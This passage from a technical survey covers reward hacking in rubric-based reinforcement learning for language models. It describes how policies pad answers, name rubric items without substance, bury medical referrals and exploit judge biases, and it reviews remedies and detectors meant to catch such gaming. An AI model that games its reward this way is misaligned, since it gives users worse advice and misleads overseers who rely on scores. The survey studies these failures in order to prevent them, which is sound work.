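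For the joint groups, the judge read several original criteria together and answered yes only if all of them held. Before training with ProRubric, the researchers' own method, a language model sorts the criteria into two to five groups, rewrites each group as a paragraph, and adds a failure clause that states when an answer fails that group regardless of what else it contains.

One training question came from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric had 32 criteria totaling 233 points. ProRubric turned them into four groups: recognizing the emergency (59 points), possible causes (118), the examination and tests to expect (36), and clear communication (20). For example, an answer fails the first group if it presents the situation as not urgent.

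The researchers trained each variant three times, and the worst run with joint groups (31.9) still beat the best run with the sum (28.4). Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-8B, whose appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the sum, but only to 45.8 under ProRubric and 47.6 with one score for the whole list. It is fairly clear, then, that the way verdicts are combined matters.

The controls for length and weights are less conclusive. Halving the length limit shortened the answers by 42 percent without restoring appropriateness, but the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's. A comparison of new answers from both policies under a tighter limit of 2,048 tokens is more convincing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the ProRubric policy's answers over those of the policy trained on the sum in 83 percent of the medical pairs with a clear winner.

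The researchers reweighted the rubrics by tripling the weight of critical criteria, removing formatting items and duplicates, and penalizing needless tests. Critical criteria made up 13.5 percent of the total. In a rubric of 30 criteria with equal starting weights, missing a critical criterion would then lose a response 3 points, while the ordinary criteria together would still be worth about 20. This falls far short of strict priority for critical criteria, so the result doesn't show that steeper weights would also fail.

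The size of the fall also depends on the judge. GPT-5.6-luna gave much lower scores throughout (33.7 for the untrained model, 14.4 for the sum and 22.4 for joint groups) but ranked the methods in nearly the same order. With a judge from the same family as the training judge, appropriateness fell only from 78.0 to 69.8 under the sum. Part of the larger fall may come from the policy learning to write answers that this family of judges wrongly accepts.

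### Why a fragment is worth less in a joint group

Take one answer, change criterion i from unmet to met, and leave everything else alone. Under a sum, the reward rises by the criterion's weight w_i divided by the total weight W, whatever else the answer contains. In a joint group with combined weight W_k, the reward rises by W_k / W if all the other criteria in the group hold, and otherwise doesn't change. Averaged over the policy's answers, the gain is

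$$\frac{W_k}{W}\cdot P(\text{the rest of the group holds}) \;=\; \frac{W_k}{W}\prod_{j \ne i} p_j$$

The second form assumes that the criteria hold independently, each with probability p_j.

The fever rubric could group the referral with three minor items that support it, such as the danger signs to watch for, and award the group's 8 of the 14 points only when an answer meets all four criteria. If the other three criteria each hold independently in 10 percent of answers, meeting the fourth adds about 0.0006 to the average reward. It adds 0.07 if they each hold in 50 percent, and 0.42 if they each hold in 90 percent. If the scores are added instead, meeting a minor item always adds 0.07.

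If the remaining six minor items are split into two groups of three, Reply B completes both groups and gets 6/14, or 0.43. Reply A gets 0.57 if its three minor items are the ones grouped with the referral. If they belong to the other groups, it gets at most 0.21, and Reply B again scores higher. Grouping protects the referral only when the policy also satisfies the other items in the referral's group.

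The accident rubric has the same problem. An answer that sends the user to a hospital but doesn't say whether to eat or drink beforehand gets none of the 59 emergency points. But an answer that fails the emergency group and passes the other three still gets 174 of 233 points, or 0.75, because ProRubric adds up the group scores.

Before any training, the researchers also checked the incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 medical questions and measuring how much the reward changed, in points out of 100.

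| Edit | Weighted sum | Joint groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a listed item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a risky, unnecessary test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Reword the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Grouping removed the reward for merely naming things, as the formula predicts, but it did almost nothing to protect the key advice. The formula may explain this too. If the untrained model's answers rarely completed the group containing the key advice, deleting that advice would barely lower the reward.

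### Results that the sum does not explain

Looser rules worked about as well as the strictest one, which suggests that compensation between criteria isn't the whole problem. The strict version of ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness, and a version that gave each group partial credit on a four-level scale scored 36.3. A single score from 1 to 10 for the whole original list did equally well, although a judge who gives such a score can let good points offset bad ones. The researchers therefore don't claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. In all the successful variants, the judge never scores a criterion alone.

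The improvement may also come partly from discretion that checklists were meant to take away. A judge who gives a verdict on a whole group of criteria, or on the whole list, can mark an answer down for rambling or for a false claim that no criterion covers.

None of the rule changes restored appropriateness to the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers attribute this to ProRubric still adding scores across groups, but appropriateness was only 36.9 even when they merged all the criteria into a single group, which left nothing to add. ProRubric may also have delayed part of the decline. In a second set of runs, the policy trained on the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps, while the ProRubric policy was still at 50.3. By step 300, the ProRubric policy had fallen to 35.3.

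The fever example also simplifies what went wrong, because trained policies often kept the key advice but buried it. In one answer, the instruction to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters. When a HealthBench user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the policy trained on summed criterion scores replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the doctors' shared criteria, one of which requires a referral that isn't lost in a long text. The ProRubric policy met both in 5,277 characters. But a buried referral still meets a criterion that requires only a referral, so requiring that criterion together with others wouldn't by itself penalize the burying.

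Results outside medicine are mixed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers on four general criteria, including directness and lack of repetition, so that subjects could be compared. The table shows the change in score from the untrained model, averaged over three runs.

| Subject | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Everyday dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
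| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

Writing improved when criterion scores were added together, even though the edits had shown that the writing rubrics also rewarded unrequested material. The researchers can't explain why. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered only 2.6 points in the one run they report, and rewriting the criteria one by one recovered about 2. ProRubric, which does both, recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a derivation, which a policy can't satisfy by naming a term, and several derivations are probably hard for a judge to check in one verdict.

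Gentler optimization helped more than any of these rules. When criterion scores were summed, a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model raised appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only slightly above its starting level, to 28.4. Ordinary training on example answers, each chosen as the best of six by rubric score, did even better in medicine, with 66.3 for appropriateness and 35.1 for coverage. Picking the best of six answers optimizes against the rubric much less than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, though the quality of the model that wrote the examples may also matter. Training on example answers also lowered accuracy on GPQA's science questions from 41.1 to 36.0 percent.

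### Too few criteria or the wrong sum

Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges prefer the untrained model once they stop using the rubric, and blamed rubrics that leave out important faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the same reversal mainly to adding up the criterion scores. In an appendix experiment that bears on both explanations, the researchers added one criterion to every rubric, asking that the response answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person who asked. Appropriateness changed as follows.

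| Rule | Original criteria | One criterion added |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One score for the whole list | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

When criterion scores were added, the new criterion recovered 8.2 of the 28.1 points lost, almost as much as grouping the original criteria did (8.9). Combining the new criterion with scoring the whole list at once recovered 18.1 points. The two remedies therefore seem to address largely separate parts of the problem, and neither explanation can account for the whole loss.

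The researchers leave the criterion out of ProRubric because it asks for nearly the same things as the doctors' criteria that measure appropriateness, so part of its effect comes from training the model on what the evaluation measures. It also had a large weight, equal to that of the average ProRubric group, and seems to have discouraged padding more than errors. The training judge marked it unmet for 54 percent of the untrained model's answers. That rose to 82 percent after the researchers inserted extra terms from the rubric, but only to 57 percent after they deleted the key sentence.

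ProRubric doesn't isolate the effect of adding criterion scores either, because its failure clauses forbid things the original rubric never mentioned and so act as new absence criteria. Removing most of these clauses lowered appropriateness by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs. The joint groups with the original wording are a cleaner test.

No rule for combining criterion scores can catch a fault that none of the criteria check. *RubricArmor* gives the example of a question about a capital city with a rubric that checks only the city's name. An answer that names the right city and adds a false statement meets every criterion, so a sum, a product and a veto all give it full marks. Missing criteria account for faults like this one and for repetition. Adding the scores together better accounts for the policy collecting easy items, and for the improvement when the same words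 went into groups.

### The cost of requiring everything

Requiring answers to meet every criterion makes success rare, and reinforcement learning needs some successes to learn from. If 70 percent of answers meet each of ten criteria, and the criteria are independent, only 0.7^10, or 2.8 percent, of answers meet all ten. In a GRPO group of eight answers, the chance that none succeeds is 0.972^8, or about 80 percent. All eight rewards are then 0, so every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from that question.

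| Criteria that must hold together | Answers that succeed | Groups of eight with no success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | Less than 0.01% |
| 3 | 34% | 3% |
| 5 | 17% | 23% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 80% |

Real criteria are rarely independent, and good answers tend to meet many at once, so the problem is usually milder than this, but it still occurs in practice. When the ProRubric researchers merged each rubric into one group, all eight answers received the same reward in 63 to 66 percent of the sampled sets. Coverage was 33.5, compared with 35.0 for two to five groups.

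Requiring criteria together also works poorly for some tasks. On ResearchQA, a test that rewards broad surveys of research, ProRubric scored 61.1, while the sum scored 62.9. A reader who wants a complete list of methods can still use one that lacks an obscure entry, but fever advice that lacks the referral isn't good enough for a parent.

### Vetoes

A veto avoids most of this drawback because it makes only a few criteria mandatory. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, added vetoes when their policy began to exploit particular criteria early in training. They examined answers with unusually high rewards, looked for recurring tricks, and wrote a filter for two of them. An answer gets a reward of 0 if it opens with praise for the user's question or includes praise for the answer itself.

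The filter's instructions are very literal. It flags "This is a great question" but not "Artificial intelligence is an interesting field", because the second sentence praises the subject rather than the question. The reply about boiling water that began with "Great question!" would get nothing, and so would a perfectly correct reply with the same opening.

Huang and colleagues report that the veto prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer. They don't compare results with and without it, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The finished model's average on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing and following instructions, rose from 65.3 to 70.5, but the veto was one of many parts of the training.

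*CARE* (2026) writes a veto as a product. If V is the set of criteria against gaming, the reward is

$$R_{\text{veto}} = R \cdot \prod_{j \in V} s_j$$

where R is the ordinary rubric reward and s_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. One violation makes the whole reward 0. *V-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar rule for answers about images. Ordinary criteria earn partial credit, but a confirmed pitfall cancels that credit and also the credit for a correct final answer.

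*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses essential criteria as the gate. The reward is 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Otherwise, it is the usual weighted sum. Oddly, an answer that scores 0.9 on both of its essential criteria gets 0, while one that scores 0.5 and 1.0 gets the weighted sum. A policy might learn to perfect one essential point and do the minimum on the other.

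Mistakes by the judge also do more harm under a veto. Suppose a rubric has five vetoes and the judge wrongly reports a violation 5 percent of the time on each. If the mistakes are independent, about 23 percent of faultless answers get a reward of 0. Under a sum, each mistake would subtract only that criterion's weight. A developer should probably reserve vetoes for faults that a judge can recognize reliably, such as opening praise, which is much easier to recognize than a subtly wrong dose.

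### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria make sense only if another holds. An answer shouldn't get credit for using evidence well if the evidence is false, and it shouldn't lose points for omitting a medical warning if it gave no medical advice. A weighted sum ignores such connections. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build them into the reward. For each rubric, their method draws a graph that links criteria to their prerequisites. It then reduces the credit for a criterion when its prerequisite looks doubtful:

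$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \bigl(\hat q_j + (1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr)$$

Here p_i is the judge's score for criterion i, between 0 and 1, and the product runs over its prerequisites. The number λ is the share of credit that remains if the prerequisite fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies.

Suppose the judge gives 0.9 for the use of evidence but only 0.2 for factual accuracy, which is a strong prerequisite for it. A sum would count the full 0.9. The graph counts 0.9 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2), or about 0.32. Hard gating, which treats the prerequisite as either met or unmet, would count 0.

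Lv and colleagues trained two small models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal tests.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Hard gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum, prerequisites written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Soft gating with the graph | 72.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because it removed too much legitimate credit. In 300 human-labeled cases, hard gating kept 23 percent of the credit that answers deserved because their prerequisites were met, while soft gating kept 65 percent. Writing the prerequisite into the criterion's text, which requires no new mathematics, recovered about half of soft gating's gain.

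These tests also use rubrics, so they show better coverage but not necessarily better answers overall. In a blind comparison, people preferred answers from the soft method to those from the sum in 72.9 percent of pairs with a clear preference, but they judged how well the answers fitted the rubric and didn't check the facts as specialists would. Lv and colleagues add that the method can't recover a criterion the rubric omits.

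Hard gating, which computes strictness from separate verdicts, did worse than a sum, while ProRubric's judge, which gave one verdict per group of criteria, did better. This only hints that the broader verdict helps more than the strictness, because the two experiments measured different things.

### Limits on average harm

Before rubric rewards became common, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) treated harmlessness as a constraint on training instead of another score to add to the reward. Annotators compared answers separately for helpfulness and for harm, so they never had to weigh one against the other. They also used a conjunctive rule, labeling an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. One model learned to predict helpfulness, R, and another a cost, C, which is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

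The original goal was to maximize R while keeping C at or below 0 for every answer. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. They solved the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets the weight of harm in the objective:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \bigl[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\bigr]$$

J_R is the average helpfulness, and J_C is the average cost plus an adjustable margin. While J_C is above its limit of 0, λ grows and harm counts for more. Once the policy is within the limit, λ shrinks. At any moment the policy is still maximizing a weighted sum, helpfulness minus λ times cost, but unlike in an ordinary sum, the weight changes during training. In human evaluations, three rounds of this training made Alpaca-7B, an early chatbot, both more helpful and less harmful.

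Limiting the average cost instead of the cost of every answer brings compensation back, this time between answers. With a margin of 0, three answers with a cost of −1 each offset one with a cost of +3. A policy could therefore meet the limit by answering most questions extremely cautiously and a few dangerously. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists later methods that tighten the limit, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the average with a safety guarantee that must hold with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs.

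## Changing the rubric to limit gaming

Grouping criteria or adding a veto changes how the verdicts on a rubric combine, but the policy is still scored on the same criteria every time a question comes up. If it finds a layout that satisfies "well organized", that layout keeps earning points until training ends. Developers have tried to prevent this by hiding part of the rubric, rewriting it during training, repairing it before training starts, or adding penalties for tricks they already know. Mahmoud and colleagues traced gaming both to judges that give credit wrongly and to criteria missing from rubrics, and most of these remedies deal mainly with one of the two.

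### Hiding part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* adapts dropout, which switches off random units of a neural network during training so that the network can't come to depend on any of them. The method removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, keeping at least three. All answers in a GRPO group are scored on the same criteria, because otherwise their scores would not be comparable. The judge still grades the full rubric in one call, so the method needs no extra calls.

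The researchers tested it on three Qwen3 models, using medical and science rubrics from RubricHub and GPT-4o-mini as the training judge. Every 20 steps, they had the policy answer questions from two other collections, the hard part of HealthBench and ResearchQA. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much as the training judge, graded the same answers. The researchers tracked four figures:

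- the stronger judge's score, as an estimate of true quality
- the gap between the two judges' scores
- the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the stronger judge rejects, which they call overclaim
- the training judge's score for answers to the training questions under the full rubric, to check that dropout doesn't just slow learning

They pay more attention to how these figures change than to their size. A training judge that is always ten points too generous produces a constant gap, but it can't make the stronger judge's score fall. With the full rubric, the stronger judge's score for the largest model on medical questions peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 percent.

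Dropout reduced the decline. The table gives the stronger judge's average score, in percent, between steps 400 and 600.

| Subject and model size | Full rubric | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion parameters | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
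| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the largest model, dropping half of the criteria also lowered overclaim from 40.4 to 37.2 percent in medicine and from 37.3 to 29.5 percent in science. The gap between the judges shrank by 1.9 points in medicine and 7.7 points in science. The score on the training questions changed by less than a point in both subjects, so dropout had not simply slowed learning.

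The science results are fairly convincing because all six dropout runs beat the full rubric. The medical gains are smaller, and nearly every figure comes from a single run. The researchers did train the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half of the criteria dropped. The run in the table averaged 26.2, but the other averaged 23.1, about the same as with the full rubric. The largest medical gain may therefore be luck. With 60 percent of the criteria dropped, the largest medical model scored slightly lower than with the full rubric (27.7).

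A short calculation suggests why dropout might work. Let δ_k be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and its group's average verdict, and w_k the criterion's weight. The answer's lead over its group is the sum of w_k δ_k. If each criterion drops out with probability f, the lead u has

$$\mathbb{E}[u] = (1-f)\sum_k w_k\delta_k, \qquad \operatorname{Var}[u] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

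Suppose two answers lead by 5 points, one through a single criterion and the other by one point on each of five criteria. With f at one half, both leads average 2.5 points, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first and only 1.1 for the second. The researchers suggest, as an intuition and not an established mechanism, that the extra noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. By the same reasoning, dropout should do less against padding, which earns a little credit on many criteria.

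Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method. At a dropout rate of one half, three criteria that measure the same thing are all dropped in only one step out of eight. The researchers therefore tried dropping criteria with similar wording as a block. In the five comparisons with one run of each kind, block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than independent dropout. For the 4-billion-parameter medical model, the two block runs averaged 25.9 and 25.1 and the two independent runs 23.1 and 26.2, so it is unclear whether block dropout helped that model.

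Neither version can add a criterion that is missing from the rubric. If no criterion forbids repetition, making every point twice doesn't lower an answer's score, whichever criteria are selected. Averaged over many steps, dropout rewards the same things as the full rubric.

### Rewriting the rubric during training

A rubric can penalize repetition only after someone has noticed it. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) looked for missing criteria in the policy's own answers. At each step, the model o3-mini compared eight answers from the current policy with eight from an earlier version. It listed differences that the rubric didn't cover and turned them into new weighted criteria, about eight per question after merging duplicates.

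One of their examples is a question about how to test for carbon dioxide, with a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer mentions limewater turning milky. One answer adds that the test is specific to carbon dioxide, which is useful. Another adds that the white solid dissolves slightly in acid, which is true but irrelevant. Both get full marks under the original rubric, but comparing them can produce a criterion that separates them.

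The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general questions and on expert science questions, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The table's first two columns of figures come from the general questions, and the last column comes from the science questions.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Corrected for length | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
| Rubrics written by people | 46.4 | 28.0 | 36.2 |
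| The same, with fixed general criteria added | 44.4 | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| The same, with criteria from single answers | 48.1 | 29.4 | 33.6 |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (initial policy) | 54.0 | 31.5 | 37.6 |
| The same, with criteria from pairs (previous policy) | 55.0 | 30.4 | 38.1 |

Comparing pairs of answers worked better than looking at single answers. Human-written rubrics raised the plain win rate by 16.4 points but did not raise the length-corrected rate. Criteria from pairs added about 8 more points to the plain rate and 2.4 to 3.5 points to the corrected rate. Most of the gain in the plain rate therefore seems to come from longer answers, even though some of the new criteria discouraged listing too much.

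Rezaei and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training:

$$\lVert g_U - g_R\rVert \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\rVert^2}\;\lVert w_I\rVert_1$$

Here g_U is the average update that a complete rubric would produce, g_R is the update from the written rubric, and the last factor is the total weight of the missing criteria. Adding a missing criterion lowers the bound. The proof assumes that the judge grades the written criteria correctly and that every criterion matters, so it doesn't cover cases where the judge gives credit wrongly or where o3-mini invented a criterion that doesn't matter.

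*DR Tulu* applies a similar idea to a model that searches the web and writes research reports. At each step, GPT-4.1 reads the policy's answers to a question together with the search results behind them, then writes criteria for new strengths and for bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to score well on citation accuracy. The method drops any of these criteria on which all answers get the same score and keeps a limited number of the rest, favoring those whose scores vary most between answers. The criteria written before training stay throughout.

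Without the changing criteria, the average score on three benchmarks was up to 2 points lower, and the difference grew during training. Reinforcement learning as a whole raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, so most of the improvement did not come from the changing criteria.

The preference for criteria that vary most seems to conflict with a result from *Rubric Dropout*. Compared with leaving the rubric unchanged, a method that gave such criteria more weight lowered the stronger judge's score to 27.0 and raised overclaim to 42.2 percent. *Rubric Dropout* suggests that the method may put more pressure on the criteria the policy is learning to game. DR Tulu may avoid this because GPT-4.1 keeps writing new criteria, including some that target the gaming.

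### Evidence for each credit

New criteria don't help if the judge credits them wrongly. To measure this problem, Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0 percent of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8 percent.

In their remedy, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there at all, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. A small separate model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, and the policy earns a reward when that model chooses correctly.

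Between training stages, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. It also rewrites vague criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", because judges had credited answers that merely noted regional differences. The method keeps a new wording only if it brings grades on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel and a separate check confirms that the meaning has not changed.

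The main result comes from PubMedQA, a test of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research, marked against an answer key. Across three models, accuracy was 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 points higher with MetaRubric than with ordinary GRPO. That comparison overstates the method's advantage. Fan and Yoon also tried other training algorithms, apparently without changing the rubric. The best of these came within 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points of MetaRubric, and 0.2 points is one question in a test of 500.

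They also trained a fresh model on the final rubric, without further changes, to see whether it would be enough by itself.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | HealthBench (hard part, accuracy) | Questions about dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.83 | 20.59 |
| GRPO with a static judge | 10.56 | 23.18 |
| Final rubric from MetaRubric, kept fixed | 9.04 | 21.78 |
| MetaRubric | 13.02 | 26.35 |

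The final rubric recovered only 5.0 and 20.7 percent of the gains. Fan and Yoon conclude that the sequence of changes matters, because each version fits the mistakes the policy is making at the time. The table also shows that the revised rubric, used as a fixed target, did worse than ordinary training with the original one. Each was run only once, so the difference may be chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that the revisions produce a better rubric in general.

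### Repairing the rubric before training

It is cheaper to fix a rubric once than to keep rewriting it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that the repair should concentrate on the best answers. When training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π₀ is the starting model, r the reward and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.2. After training, about 40 percent of answers are of the kind that used to make up the top tenth, and only 8 percent of the kind that made up the bottom half. A reward that ranks poor answers in the wrong order does little harm, but one that can't tell excellent answers from good ones affects much of what the trained model writes.

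In this method, GPT-4.1 drafts a rubric, uses it to score a pool of answers from strong models, and compares the top two. The differences between them become new or sharper criteria, and the process repeats. The table shows how often the resulting medical policy beat Qwen3-8B, a stronger model related to the one being trained, as judged by GPT-4.1.

| Answers behind the refinement | Win rate | HealthBench score |
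|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| One pair from a good model | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| One pair from an excellent model | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Four pairs from an excellent model | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Four pairs from various excellent models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both so that any shortfall would come from the rubric and not from a difference between two models' judgments. The win rates are therefore poor evidence of quality in general, but the HealthBench scores, which are based on doctors' criteria, also improved.

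Excellent answers from other models are not written to exploit the rubric, so comparing them may never expose its loopholes. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use AI agents to search for loopholes. One agent writes an answer that meets every criterion despite a serious defect, and another confirms that the defect is real. A repair agent then changes the rubric. The change is kept only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing agent finds the other valid criteria intact. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row bring no change.

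On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1 percent of the time, compared with 74.0 percent for Zhang and colleagues' method and 70.1 percent for unrepaired rubrics. The repairs helped less when the agent only described possible defects without writing an answer (71.7 percent) or wrote answers without trying to make them bad (72.8 percent). The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the repairs mostly improved existing criteria.

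Policies trained on the repaired rubrics scored best in 13 of 15 comparisons judged by GPT-4.1. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval win rate rose from 27.7 to 39.6 percent, or from 28.9 to 33.6 percent after correction for length. Training on Zhang and colleagues' rubrics gave a slightly higher uncorrected rate (40.0 percent) but a lower corrected one (31.9 percent). Yang and colleagues treat these results as only "indirect evidence" against gaming, which seems right.

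A rubric that survives seven rounds of attack could still reward gaming, because an attack counts only if the bad answer gets full marks. The policies in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment gamed their rubrics a few points at a time while their scores were far from full marks.

### Penalties for known tricks

If developers know how a policy cheats, they can add a criterion against it to every rubric. In *AdvancedIF*, researchers at Meta did this when training Llama 4 Maverick to follow complicated instructions. The trained model scored 6.7 points higher on their own test, where o3-mini checks each reply against criteria written by people and passes it only if it meets all of them. But the training also used a purpose-built rubric writer and judge, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the added criteria.

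Rezaei and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison. Fixed general criteria, taken from the checklists of Viswanathan and colleagues, lowered the plain AlpacaEval win rate by 2 points and raised the length-corrected win rate by 2.3, roughly the effect expected from a penalty on padding. Criteria drawn from pairs of answers did better on both measures, probably because they fit the question.

Excess length is the easiest form of gaming to penalize because measuring it doesn't require a judge. Goel and colleagues rejected research plans over 750 words. But a limit doesn't distinguish padding from necessary detail, and in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, halving the maximum length shortened the answers without making them more appropriate. Fan and Yoon use a softer penalty. Their judge rates relevance, coherence and concision from 0 to 1, and they multiply the rubric reward by (1 + Q)/2, where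 Q is the lowest of the three ratings. A rambling answer with a Q of 0.2 keeps 60 percent of its rubric reward. This penalty catches more kinds of padding than a word limit, but it again depends on the judge's impression.

### Finding out when gaming starts

To compare remedies, researchers need to know when gaming begins, which nobody knows in ordinary training. Wang and colleagues built CHERRL, the set-up with known biases planted in a judge, partly to solve this problem. Because they know the size of the planted bonus, they can track how much of the reward comes from it and how many high-scoring answers contain the favored feature. They count gaming as having started once both figures pass their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common starting point.

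They then used these dates to test detectors. Their own detector is an AI agent that sees the questions, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the bonus. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about the trick, and narrows down when the trick began. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means that, early in training, the feature appeared more often in successful answers than in others.

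| Task and favored feature | Odds ratio | Start of gaming (step) | Detector's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 75 |
| Medicine, certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 86 |
| Medicine, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 454 |
| Instructions, certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 0.86 | 301 | 383 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 482 |

The detector's errors total 120 steps, 82 of them from the format bias. That bias spread slowly, and under some thresholds it began as late as step 443. General coding agents' errors on the same task totaled 198 to 420 steps. Monitors that looked at one step at a time missed three of the six cases entirely, which makes sense because a single answer containing a blessing looks harmless.

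This comparison doesn't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm, because all six runs contained gaming. Each run had only one planted bias, whereas a real judge has many. The detector doesn't correct anything, but a developer could use its findings to write a new criterion.

### Whether the remedies stop gaming or delay it

Dropout reduced gaming but did not stop it. The largest science model fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of the criteria dropped. When the researchers extended training to two full passes through the data, the dropout runs stayed ahead of the full-rubric runs.

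Some evidence suggests that dropout does more than slow the same decline. When the training judge wrongly credited 40 percent of medical criteria, the stronger judge's score was 31.3 percent with dropout and 28.5 percent without. When the training judge wrongly credited 35 percent of science criteria, the scores were 52.5 and 50.8 percent. These comparisons rest on single runs.

Stopping early would have helped more than dropout. With the full rubric, the largest science model peaked at 67.5 percent, ten points above the dropout run's later average. A developer who can occasionally check the model with a stronger judge could keep the version from the peak. Dropout is more useful to someone who can't tell when the peak has passed.

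For the other remedies, the evidence consists mostly of benchmark scores, which can rise while gaming continues. The growing benefit of new criteria in *DR Tulu* suggests that rewriting a rubric doesn't just postpone the problem, but *DR Tulu* also found that a higher training reward didn't always bring better benchmark results. In two of the eight settings where Wang and colleagues planted a bias, the policy never exploited it, but they suspect it would have with more training. A remedy that makes a trick harder to discover could therefore appear to stop gaming entirely in a short experiment, such as one that ends at step 400.

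Nor do the main results include people's judgments of the trained policies' answers. People contributed in other ways.

| Work | What people provided | What judged the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| *Rubric Dropout* | Doctors' criteria in HealthBench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Rezaei and colleagues | Rubrics, and grades used to choose the judge | Gemini 2.5 Pro, public benchmarks |
| *DR Tulu* | Criteria they wrote or checked | Public benchmarks |
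| Fan and Yoon | Doctors' criteria, expert answer labels | GPT-5.5, an answer key |
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts' criteria in two benchmarks | GPT-4.1, public benchmarks |
| Yang and colleagues | Users' requests | GPT-4.1 |
| *AdvancedIF* | Requests, rubrics, verdicts for training the judge | o3-mini, public benchmarks |

A stronger model is a reasonable check on a weaker one, but Rao and Callison-Burch found that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. If a policy learns to exploit a mistake that the training judge and the stronger judge share, both scores will rise and the remedy will appear to work. A test with people doesn't need to be large. In Goel and colleagues' study, 25 experts were enough to reveal side effects of the training.
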